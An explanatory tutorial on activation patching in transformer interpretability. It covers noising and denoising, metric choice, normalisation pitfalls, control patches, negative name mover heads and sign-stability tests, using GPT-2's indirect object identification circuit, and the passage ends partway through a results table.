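# Telling a real circuit from noise in activation patching results

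## What a patching experiment measures and where noise comes in

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one prompt, replaces a chosen internal activation (the numbers that one part of the network outputs) with the activation saved from a run on a different prompt, and measures how the network's output changes. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. Researchers usually use it to find a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out the behaviour.

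Patching almost any component has some effect, because almost every activation differs at least slightly between two prompts. An experiment therefore produces a long list of numbers, few of them exactly zero, and the researcher has to decide which ones are evidence of the circuit. To do that, the researcher needs to understand what each number measures and what "noise" can mean in a system that contains no randomness.

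### The model and the task

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, so the last token's vector can include information about a name near the beginning of the sentence. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, the network's blocks of ordinary neurons) transform each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which determine the probabilities for the next token.

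The running example is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" should be completed with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model, does this. They attributed most of the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are spread evenly over 12 layers.

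Their main measure was the logit difference, which in the running example is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work, lists logits of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John" on a nearly identical prompt. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John" (70.1% against 4.5%). The choice of measure can change both the sign and the size of a result.

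### One patch, then 144

A patching experiment needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The clean prompt is the one above. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* corrupts the task in the same way. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The measure is "Mary" minus "John" throughout, so it is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. For a similar pair of prompts about handing over a bag, the figures in the TransformerLens demo give +3.34 and −3.20.

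To patch a single head, the researcher then does the following:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output at every position.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, say 3.34.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Everything later in the network recomputes from the altered vectors.
4. Record the new logit difference. Suppose it has fallen to 2.54 (an invented figure).

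Patching corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising. In denoising, the researcher saves the head's output from the clean prompt, inserts it into the corrupted run, and measures how far the answer moves back towards "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

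Noising, which corrupts part of a clean run, and denoising, which restores part of a corrupted run, can find different components. In a toy circuit where component C needs correct input from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the circuit, so noising finds both. Denoising misses both, because restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two inputs, denoising finds both and noising misses both, because either input is enough to produce the correct output. Real networks contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take over when another head fails. An activation saved from the clean run also reflects every clean computation before it, so restoring one late head can repair the output while earlier parts of the same circuit still run on corrupted input.

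A patch measures only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts in the IOI pair are English, both mention John and Mary, and both repeat one of the names. A head that detects only that a name is repeated has roughly the same output in both runs, so patching it has an effect near zero even if the behaviour depends on it. To find that head, the researcher needs a different corruption, such as replacing the second "John" with a third name, Alice.

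A sweep repeats the patch for every component of one type. Sweeping the 144 heads takes 146 runs per prompt pair: one clean, one corrupted and 144 patched. The results usually appear as a 12-by-12 grid coloured by effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, averaged their IOI sweeps over 500 prompts, which comes to 72,000 patched runs.

### Which way the sign points

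Noising a helpful head lowers the logit difference and denoising it raises the logit difference, so the raw changes have opposite signs. From here on, the effect of a patch follows one convention:

- noising effect = clean logit difference − patched logit difference
- denoising effect = patched logit difference − corrupted logit difference

A positive effect then means that the component supports the behaviour in both directions of patching. The invented head above has a noising effect of 3.34 − 2.54 = 0.80. If denoising it moved the corrupted run from −3.20 to −2.90, its denoising effect would be 0.30. A negative effect means that the component works against the right answer, and some heads do so consistently.

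Published papers do not all follow this sign convention, so a reader who compares two heatmaps without checking can get the conclusion backwards. Wang and colleagues report the change after patching in corrupted activations, so their supporting heads appear as drops. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score as patched minus clean, which also makes a supporting component negative. Zhang and Nanda use patched minus corrupted and divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, select connections by absolute score, so the sign does not affect the selection.

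### Four things that go by the name of noise

Unless the corruption is random, repeating a patch with the same weights, prompts and component gives the same number, up to rounding error. There is therefore no measurement error to average away, and getting the same result on a rerun isn't evidence that the circuit is real. Uncertainty enters in four ways when a researcher uses this number to make a claim about the model's behaviour.

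**Variation between prompt pairs.** The TransformerLens demo runs eight IOI prompts, and their logit differences range from 1.72 to 5.77 before anyone patches anything. Their average is 3.55 and their standard deviation 1.37. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average over all the prompts that the sample stands for; it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here about 0.48. (That the demo's average lands within 0.01 of the figure for 100,000 prompts is luck.)

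Effects vary in the same way. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects of edges (the connections between components) in GPT-2 small, one prompt pair at a time. The standard deviation across pairs was often close to half the mean. They conclude that an edge's importance is a random variable rather than a fixed property. A spread this large means that a single pair can't be trusted, but the average over many pairs can still be precise. For example, a mean effect of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20 has a standard error of only 0.02 over 100 independent pairs.

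When the result is a whole circuit and no simple formula applies, researchers can use a bootstrap. They repeat the analysis on many datasets drawn with replacement from the original and see how much the results vary. Méloux and colleagues did this with 100 resampled datasets.

**Extremes from looking at many components.** Even if none of the 144 heads were involved in the task, their average effects over a sample of prompts would still scatter around zero. The null distribution is the distribution of effects expected from such an irrelevant component. A p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of an effect at least as large as the observed one. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, about seven of the 144 irrelevant heads would count as significant. If their effects were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average.

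In a 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result in a language model with random weights. Some correlations between the model's activations and the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, tested layer by layer and direction by direction, had p-values below 0.05. A routine correction for multiple tests would remove those results. The paper also describes harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than a random network produces.

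A patch can also change the logit difference by disrupting the model in general. The corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.20. If a patch damages the computation so badly that "Mary" and "John" get the same logit, the difference rises to zero. That counts as a denoising effect of 3.20, almost half of the full gap of 6.54, even though the patch carried no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive and advise checking the two logits separately.

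The corruption can also disrupt the model's normal processing. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name with adding random noise to its embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. One early head normally attends from the repeated name back to its first occurrence. This pattern largely disappeared under random noise, and they suspect that such inputs break the mechanism under study. Averaging over more prompts does not remove a disruption that recurs on every prompt.

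**Error in approximate scores.** A model has far more edges than heads, and patching each one exactly is often too expensive. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients, which give the rate at which the logit difference changes as an activation changes:

noising effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the logit difference

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to edges and scores all of them in two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the straight-line trend at one point holds all the way to the corrupted value. According to the TransformerLens documentation, the estimate is good for small activations, such as the output of a single head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean, while the standard deviation of exact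 effects was about half their mean.

A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, but it does not remove the error. Wu and colleagues proved that its scores can rank two contributions differently from real patching, even when the contributions are additive. More prompts will not necessarily correct a wrong ranking. However, researchers can feasibly run exact patches on a short list of leading candidates, which gives the correct ranking among them.

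### Finding candidates and testing a circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two ways of using patching. In exploratory patching, the researcher patches components one at a time, usually in a sweep, to find candidates and form a hypothesis. In confirmatory patching, the researcher tests a stated circuit, typically by noising everything outside it at once and checking that the behaviour survives. Small, narrow changes to the prompt suit exploration because they help identify what each component tracks. Confirmation needs a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit supposedly responds to.

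A patching result also needs to be tested on prompts that played no part in the search. If the average effect of each of the 144 irrelevant heads has a standard error of 0.05, the top head will show an effect of about 0.13 on the prompts used to select it. Measuring it again on those prompts will give the same value because the computation is deterministic, and this can look like a replication. On fresh prompts, its expected effect is zero. The effect of a head that belongs to the circuit will usually shrink a little on fresh prompts too, since some luck helped put it at the top of the list, but most of the effect should remain.

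Researchers should set some prompts aside before the sweep and use them only after writing down the proposed circuit and what would count as failure. What the test covers depends on how much those prompts differ from the ones in the sweep. Using new names in the same sentence pattern guards against results that depend on which prompts happened to be sampled, but it doesn't test whether the same circuit handles other wordings. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small often uses different circuits for different templates of the same task.

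## Choosing a measure on which sign and size can be trusted

The size and sign of a patching effect can depend on the measure used, and the logit difference is only one option. Another is log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, though some researchers use the probability itself. A third is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first. All of these come from the same logits, so researchers can compute them all after the patched run with almost no extra computation.

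### Why effects add up in logits

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the last token's vector is a sum. The model computes a word's logit by multiplying this vector by a fixed vector for the word, so the logit difference is also roughly a sum, with one term per component. The sum is only approximate because the model rescales the last token's vector just before this step, and because later components' outputs depend on what earlier ones added. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the running example, this head adds 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", whatever the other components contribute.

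To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible words, a logit difference of d would give "Mary" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d). Under that simplification, a patch that raises the logit for "Mary" by 2 has these effects:

| Logit difference before and after | Change in log-probability | Change in probability | Does the top answer change? |
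|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | +1.98 | +1.6 points | No |
| −1 to +1 | +1.00 | +46.2 points | Yes |
| +4 to +6 | +0.02 | +1.6 points | No |

The patch adds the same amount in every row, but its effect on probability is about 30 times as large in the middle row as in the other two. Log-probability rises by almost the full amount when "Mary" is far behind and barely changes when "Mary" is well ahead. Accuracy changes only where the patch changes the top answer.

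Some measures can show a sharp jump where the underlying change is gradual. Heimersheim and Nanda show a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15. Its probability jumps around layer 17 and then flattens out, although the logit difference increases only modestly around that layer. A reader who saw only one of these curves could pick a different "key layer" from a reader who saw another.

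The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both names equally. A head that promotes names in general helps the model finish the sentence, but it does nothing to choose between Mary and John. Log-probability and probability both give that head credit. (The difference between two log-probabilities is the same number as the logit difference, because the total that the model divides by drops out.)

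Some tasks have many right answers. If a prompt says that a war began in 1745 and asks for the year it ended, every ending from 46 to 99 is acceptable. *Beyond Patching* (2026) subtracts the total probability of the other years from that of the acceptable ones, on the grounds that raw logits can mislead when the candidates' total probability differs between prompts. That is a fair reason to report probability as well, but the thresholds in the table remain. Summing logits can also mislead when the groups differ in size. Zhang and Nanda subtracted the summed logits of the smaller years from those of the larger ones. There are 54 endings above 45 and 45 below it, so a component that raises every year's logit by 1 would score +9 without favouring either side. Averaging within each group removes this problem. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several measures on lists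 of animate and inanimate words and chose the averaged logits, partly because the values were closer together when measured as probabilities.

Accuracy is more useful later, when a researcher tests a complete circuit to see whether the model still answers correctly. In an exploratory sweep, it misses every component that contributes to the outcome without deciding it.

### How probability can hide a negative head

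Probability can miss negative heads, which work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They denoised one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. With probability, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a negative head was detected only if its effect was below −0.027.

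On the corrupted prompts, the model gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03. A patch can't push a probability below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. Head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, counting from zero), which Wang and colleagues had already identified as working against the right answer, scored −0.022 and went undetected, because detection would have required it to remove almost all the remaining probability. Logit differences have no such lower limit, and scoring the same patches that way did detect the head.

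Zhang and Nanda then replaced all three names in the prompt with unrelated ones, which cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Probability now missed both of the known negative heads, while logit difference still found them.

The floor is a problem for denoising. In a noising experiment, the right name starts with an average probability of 0.48, which can rise or fall. But on a task that the model completes with 99% confidence, noising would hide negative heads because the probability would have almost no room to rise.

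### Gaussian noise against token replacement

How the prompt is corrupted also affects the scores. When Zhang and Nanda published their comparison in 2023, researchers were using two methods and had little agreement on which was better. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, typically with three times the embeddings' standard deviation. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to trace factual recall to the middle MLP layers. The other, token replacement, swaps the key tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", so the corrupted prompt is still ordinary text with an answer of its own.

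For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With token replacement, the peak was barely noticeable, and across different window sizes it was two to five times lower than with noise. The choice of measure also changed which position appeared to matter more. With noise, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times that at its middle tokens when scored in probability, but only 0.77 times when scored in logits.

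On IOI they detected these heads:

| Corruption | Measure | Supporting heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

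Head 0.10 is the early head whose attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. It normally helps with the task, so listing it among the negative heads gets its sign wrong. Noise also disrupted attention in later layers. The heads that copy the answer to the output give 58% of their attention to the right name on clean prompts, but under noise they gave it 26% and the wrong name 21%. Restoring the heads that steer them recovered the whole logit difference under token replacement (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it under noise (0.49).

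A task about years gave a starker result. Under noise, head 6.1 came out as negative in logits and as supporting in probability.

Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement and logit difference, but their evidence against noise is mixed. Every head in the table belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already found, so noise didn't produce any false components on IOI. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, token replacement produced peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. They tested no larger model and only patched in the denoising direction.

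Later work supports the advice on corruption, with some reservations. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in models that answer questions about images. Swapping a photo of a puppy for one of a goat highlighted middle MLP layers, while adding noise to the image highlighted only the last ones. They judged the first result correct largely because earlier studies had also pointed to middle layers, so its agreement with those studies is not an independent check.

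Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, using an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase planted in its training data. They corrupted the phrase with either noise or the embeddings of common English words, on 30 prompts with five random draws each. Noise made the model produce garbage, such as code fragments and repeated characters, in 6 of the 10 cases they read. Even so, recovery under the two methods differed by no more than about 3 percentage points when the researchers restored the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 31. At layer 3, however, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words, probably because later heads still needed to read the other tokens of the phrase, which noise had made unreadable.

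In Kulumba and colleagues' results, noise produced a narrower gap between the clean and corrupted runs than common words did. The median corrupted score was −0.9 under noise and −2.4 under common words, compared with about +5.5 with the phrase intact. These figures count against their conclusion that noise inflates recovery by widening the gap, and at layer 3 noise hid an effect.

### Dividing by the gap

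Recovery percentages like these come from a normalised score:

normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The hypothetical head from earlier, which moved the corrupted run by 0.30 out of a gap of 6.54, scores 4.6%. Normalising makes scores comparable across tasks with different gaps. A score can be below 0% or above 100%, and neither is a mistake in itself.

Normalising each prompt separately and then averaging can exaggerate a patch's effect. Suppose a patch moves the logit difference by 0.1 on each of two prompts. On the first, the gap between the two versions of the prompt is 6, so the score is 1.7%. On the second, the gap is only 0.2, so the same change scores 50%. The scores average 25.8%. Dividing the average change by the average gap (0.1 by 3.1) gives 3.2%, which is a much better description of a patch that did almost nothing.

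Small gaps can also change the ranking of heads. Suppose that, on the same two prompts, head A has an effect of 0.1 where the gap is 0.2, head B has an effect of 1.2 where the gap is 6, and each has no effect on its other prompt. Averaging the scores ranks A above B, at 25% to 10%, but the ratio of averages ranks B above A, at 19.4% to 1.6%.

Dividing by the gap can also give a score the wrong sign. If the model prefers the wrong answer on the clean prompt, the gap can be negative, and a change towards the right answer then gets a negative score. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) avoids this by dividing by the absolute value of the gap, and replaces a gap of exactly zero with 1. This fixes the sign, but dividing by a gap of 0.01 still multiplies every change by 100.

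Zhang and Nanda traced a large peak in earlier work on arithmetic to the same cause. That work used a measure that divides by the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run, and token replacement had made that probability tiny.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) caps extreme scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles because some gaps are close to zero. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) averages the scores of individual prompts, which is less of a worry there because the gaps average 10 to 13 logits. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) takes the most careful approach, dividing one average by another and confirming that the denominator stays positive in every bootstrap resample. A ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts with large gaps, so it makes sense to report the raw effect in logits beside it.

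### When a broken model looks half repaired

A well-behaved denominator does not protect against the false positive described earlier, in which a denoising patch merely destroys information and leaves the two names level. If the corrupted run scores −4 and the clean run +4, such a patch moves the score to 0, which reads as 50% recovery. In the table below, with invented logits, three very different patches all get that score:

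| Run | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" | Difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18 | 14 | +4 | 100% |
| Corrupted | 14 | 18 | −4 | 0% |
| Patch adds support for "Mary" | 18 | 18 | 0 | 50% |
| Patch removes support for "John" | 14 | 14 | 0 | 50% |
| Patch damages both | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% |

Looking at each answer's logit separately distinguishes the two patches. Only the first added support for "Mary". The second shows that the component was supporting "John" in the corrupted run, but zeroing the component's output might have had the same effect.

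Log-probabilities are worth checking as well, because logits have no fixed baseline, and adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the output. Suppose "John" has a probability of 70% and "Mary" 1.3% in the corrupted run. If a patch damages the model so badly that all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary become equally likely, the logit difference rises by 4, but the log-probability of "Mary" falls from −4.4 to −10.8. This check doesn't catch a patch that only removes support for "John", because removing the main competitor raises the log-probability of "Mary". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference and the log-probability of each answer side by side.

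It also helps to check whether the score passes zero. Removing information can make the two names equally likely, but to make "Mary" more likely the patch has to favour "Mary" in some way. A model may lean towards one name whatever the sentence says, so the researcher should run the test with the names in both roles. A score that stays below zero proves little, because most single heads, including real members of the circuit, are too weak to change which name the model prefers.

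Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, used a similar safeguard. Their models followed rules such as "output dog if the number is greater than 5, otherwise cat". They counted a patch as flipping the answer only if "dog" and "cat" together still had a probability of at least 0.30. Under this condition, random vectors of the same length as the real activations flipped the answer about 2% of the time.

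### Control patches

Single heads usually need a different check, a control patch, in which the researcher takes the activation from a donor prompt that shares the property under study with the run that receives it. The corrupted IOI prompt has the answer "John", so a control donor could be "John and Mary went to the park. Mary gave a basket of fruit to", which has the same answer. If a head specifically tracks who receives the object, swapping in this activation should change almost nothing. If the real patch moves the score by 4.0 and the control moves it by 3.8, only 0.2 of the 4.0 depends on the answer.

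Thavarasa and Sukumar found a clear difference using a control of this kind in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Patching one middle layer from a prompt whose number fell on the other side of 5 changed the answer almost every time, while patching it from an unrelated prompt with the same answer changed it about 4% of the time.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a contrasting case, a head in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that looked important for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing the group of five heads that it led damaged performance on the task, and restoring this head's clean activation repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, which looks like evidence that the head carries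 the instruction to add. But in a control, an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the increase is not grounds for saying that the head transferred addition. Quirke gives no error bars, so the figures don't show that the control's effect is really larger.

Several other papers from 2026 use controls that answer slightly different questions:

- *RouteVerify* (2026) patches a run with its own activations, which should change nothing and so exposes bugs in the code. It also replaces the difference between donor and receiver with a random direction of equal length, to see how much the sheer size of the change matters.
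- *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors with the same rule but different tokens, and separately patches randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The real patch has to beat both.
- *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) takes activations from the wrong item. Patches from the matching item recovered about 100% or more, while the average recovery from the wrong items was negative.

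It is unclear how common such controls are across the field, and Quirke notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard way to validate patching results. A control donor that is nearly identical to the receiving prompt will have almost no effect whatever the head does, so the control should differ from that prompt at least as much as the real donor does.

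## Reading the sign of an effect

The effect of a patch, whether positive (supporting the right answer) or negative (opposing it), is always relative to the donor. In a noising experiment, a head that writes straight to the output has roughly this effect:

effect ≈ contribution on the clean prompt − contribution on the donor prompt

The contribution is the amount that the head's output adds to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

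Suppose a head lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to by 1. On the clean prompt it attends to "Mary" and contributes −1 to the logit difference. On the corrupted prompt it attends to "John" and contributes +1. The patch therefore raises the logit difference by 2, so the effect is −2. If the donor prompt instead contained three unrelated names, the head would lower the logit of one of them and contribute nothing to the difference, so the effect would be −1.

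A head can affect the logits directly or through later heads, and an ordinary patch mixes the two effects. Wang and colleagues separated them with path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes and holds the other heads at their clean values. When they patched only each head's direct path to the final logits, three heads stood out for supporting the right name (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and two for opposing it (10.7 and 11.10). They called the supporting heads name mover heads, because they attend to a name and copy it to the output, and the opposing ones negative name mover heads.

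### Why a model contains heads that oppose the right answer

The two negative heads consistently push down the name they attend to, and their weights confirm that this is not an artifact of patching. Wang and colleagues used the weights to work out what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the negative heads, they reversed the sign of that output and checked whether the name was then among the top five tokens. It was in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head.

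McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Consider the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word that has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more probable.

The mechanism that helps on the proverb hurts on IOI, because there the word the model is about to copy is the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 attends back to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's top answer.

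Two results from McDougall and colleagues support this account. From the weights alone, they calculated that for 84.7% of GPT-2 small's vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on a large sample of web text. The remaining copy suppression preserved 76.9% of the head's original effect on the model's predictions. Nearly a quarter of the effect is unexplained, but this test is far broader than a patching result on one sentence pattern.

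It is less clear why training produces such heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this when they removed head 10.7's direct effect and the model went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But they offer hedging as one of several theories. Another is that the heads exist to correct naive copying by earlier layers. Copy suppression also occurs in other models. A search for the same mechanism in GPT-2 medium picked out two of the three most negative heads on IOI, and there were weaker examples in the Pythia family.

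A negative sign also depends on the rest of the model working normally. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Backup heads started copying the name, the negative heads suppressed it less, and head 10.7's effect turned positive. In a similar experiment, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads, which reduce the logit difference less when there is less copying to suppress.

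### How leaving out negative heads flatters a circuit

If a researcher keeps only the components with positive effects, the resulting circuit can outperform the model it is supposed to explain. Wang and colleagues' results show this directly. They ran their circuit by replacing every head outside it with its average output, taken over prompts with three unrelated names, and then removed the negative heads as well:

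| What runs | Average logit difference | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.56 | 100% |
| Circuit of 26 heads | 3.10 | 87% |
| Circuit without 11.10 | 3.13 | 88% |
| Circuit without 10.7 | 3.27 | 92% |
| Circuit without either | 4.07 | 114% |

Removing one negative head barely changes the score, but removing both adds almost a full logit. Copy suppression explains this: once head 10.7 has lowered the name's logit, the later head 11.10 has little left to suppress, and if 10.7 is missing, 11.10 suppresses the name instead. A sweep that patches one head at a time can therefore understate the pair's combined effect.

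A circuit can also score close to the full model because two mistakes cancel. Suppose a model's helpful components contribute +6 in total and its harmful ones −2, for a logit difference of 4. A circuit that includes only two-thirds of the helpful contributions and none of the harmful ones also scores 4, so it appears to match the model perfectly.

Something like this happened when Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their full circuit was off by 0.46. They exposed the simpler circuit by knocking out the same groups of heads in both the circuit and the model. The model kept much more of its performance than the circuit did, so the circuit was missing parts that the model could fall back on. (Under a search for the most damaging groups, both circuits did badly.)

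Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem of negative components unsolved. One partial remedy is to compare the circuit's whole output with the model's using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL divergence penalises a circuit for being too confident as well as too weak, but it also penalises differences unrelated to the task, such as a change in the probability of "the". A simpler precaution is to report the circuit's score with and without its negative components, and to treat a score above 100% as a sign that some negative components are missing from the circuit.

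### Counting signs

Since a real effect can have either sign, the natural test for noise is whether the sign stays the same across prompt pairs. A component unrelated to the task should raise the logit difference about as often as it lowers it.

The sign test gives the probability that an effect has the same sign on every pair by chance. If each of n independent pairs is equally likely to give a positive or a negative effect, that probability is 2 × (1/2)^n, where the factor of 2 covers both the all-positive and all-negative cases. For five pairs it is 0.0625, so in a sweep of 144 irrelevant heads, about nine would have the same sign on all five pairs by chance.

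When some pairs disagree, the p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one:

| Pairs with the same sign | Two-sided p-value | Expected number among 144 irrelevant heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.0625 | 9 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.002 | 0.3 |
| 15 of 20 | 0.041 | 6 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.0004 | 0.06 |
| 65 of 100 | 0.0035 | 0.5 |

A result of 15 out of 20 passes the usual significance cut-off of 0.05, but in a sweep, six irrelevant heads would do as well by chance. A sweep therefore needs a stricter cut-off than a test of one head chosen in advance.

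The sign test ignores the size of each effect, so a single extreme prompt has little influence on it, but its result can disagree with the average. If a head has an effect of −0.05 on 18 prompts and +2 on the other two, the sign is reliably negative (p = 0.0004) while the average effect is +0.155. The average is positive only because of those two prompts, so someone should read them.

Ignoring size also makes the test weak for small effects. Suppose a head's effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. About 69% of its effects will be positive, but the chance of getting at least 15 positive effects out of 20 is only 38%. A researcher who drops every head that fails the test will lose many heads with small but real effects.

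The pairs also have to be independent. If 20 prompts use the same two names in the same sentence and differ only in the object, they may behave more like one prompt than 20.

### Sign stability in practice

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to edges by computing EAP-IG scores, which are gradient-based estimates of edge effects, on ten samples of data from the same task. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, the figure was 6.5% on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Both figures exclude edges whose average score was practically zero (below one millionth).

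Nikankin and colleagues treat these unstable edges as possible noise. But their figures also imply that more than 90% of the edges they counted kept the same sign in all ten samples. An irrelevant edge would do that only 0.2% of the time if the samples were independent, or about 18% of the time if they were bootstrap resamples of one dataset, which share that dataset's sampling error. So most of those edges probably have a real average score, however small, or a steady error in the gradient estimate. A circuit is supposed to be a small part of the model, so a stable sign can't distinguish it from everything else, and checking for one can at best remove some bad candidates.

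Nikankin and colleagues built a filter on this basis. They drew ten bootstrap datasets, scored every edge on each, and calculated a confidence interval for each edge's average score. They kept a positive edge if its whole interval was above a fixed threshold, and a negative edge if its whole interval was below it.

To see whether this improved the circuits, they used two scores from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods. Both scores start from faithfulness, which compares logit differences:

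faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every component patched. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the full model. The benchmark computes faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots it against size.

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under this curve. Higher is better.
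- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect match at every size.

If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR would be 1.5, better than a perfect copy of the model would score. CMD would be 0.5, the same as for circuits that recover only half of the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues introduced the two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR suits someone who wants to find the components that help with a task, while CMD suits someone who wants to explain everything the model does on the task, including the components that hurt performance.

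The table gives Nikankin and colleagues' results on validation data, comparing the standard greedy selection with the same selection after the bootstrap filter:

| Model and task | CPR without filter | CPR with filter | CMD without filter | CMD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
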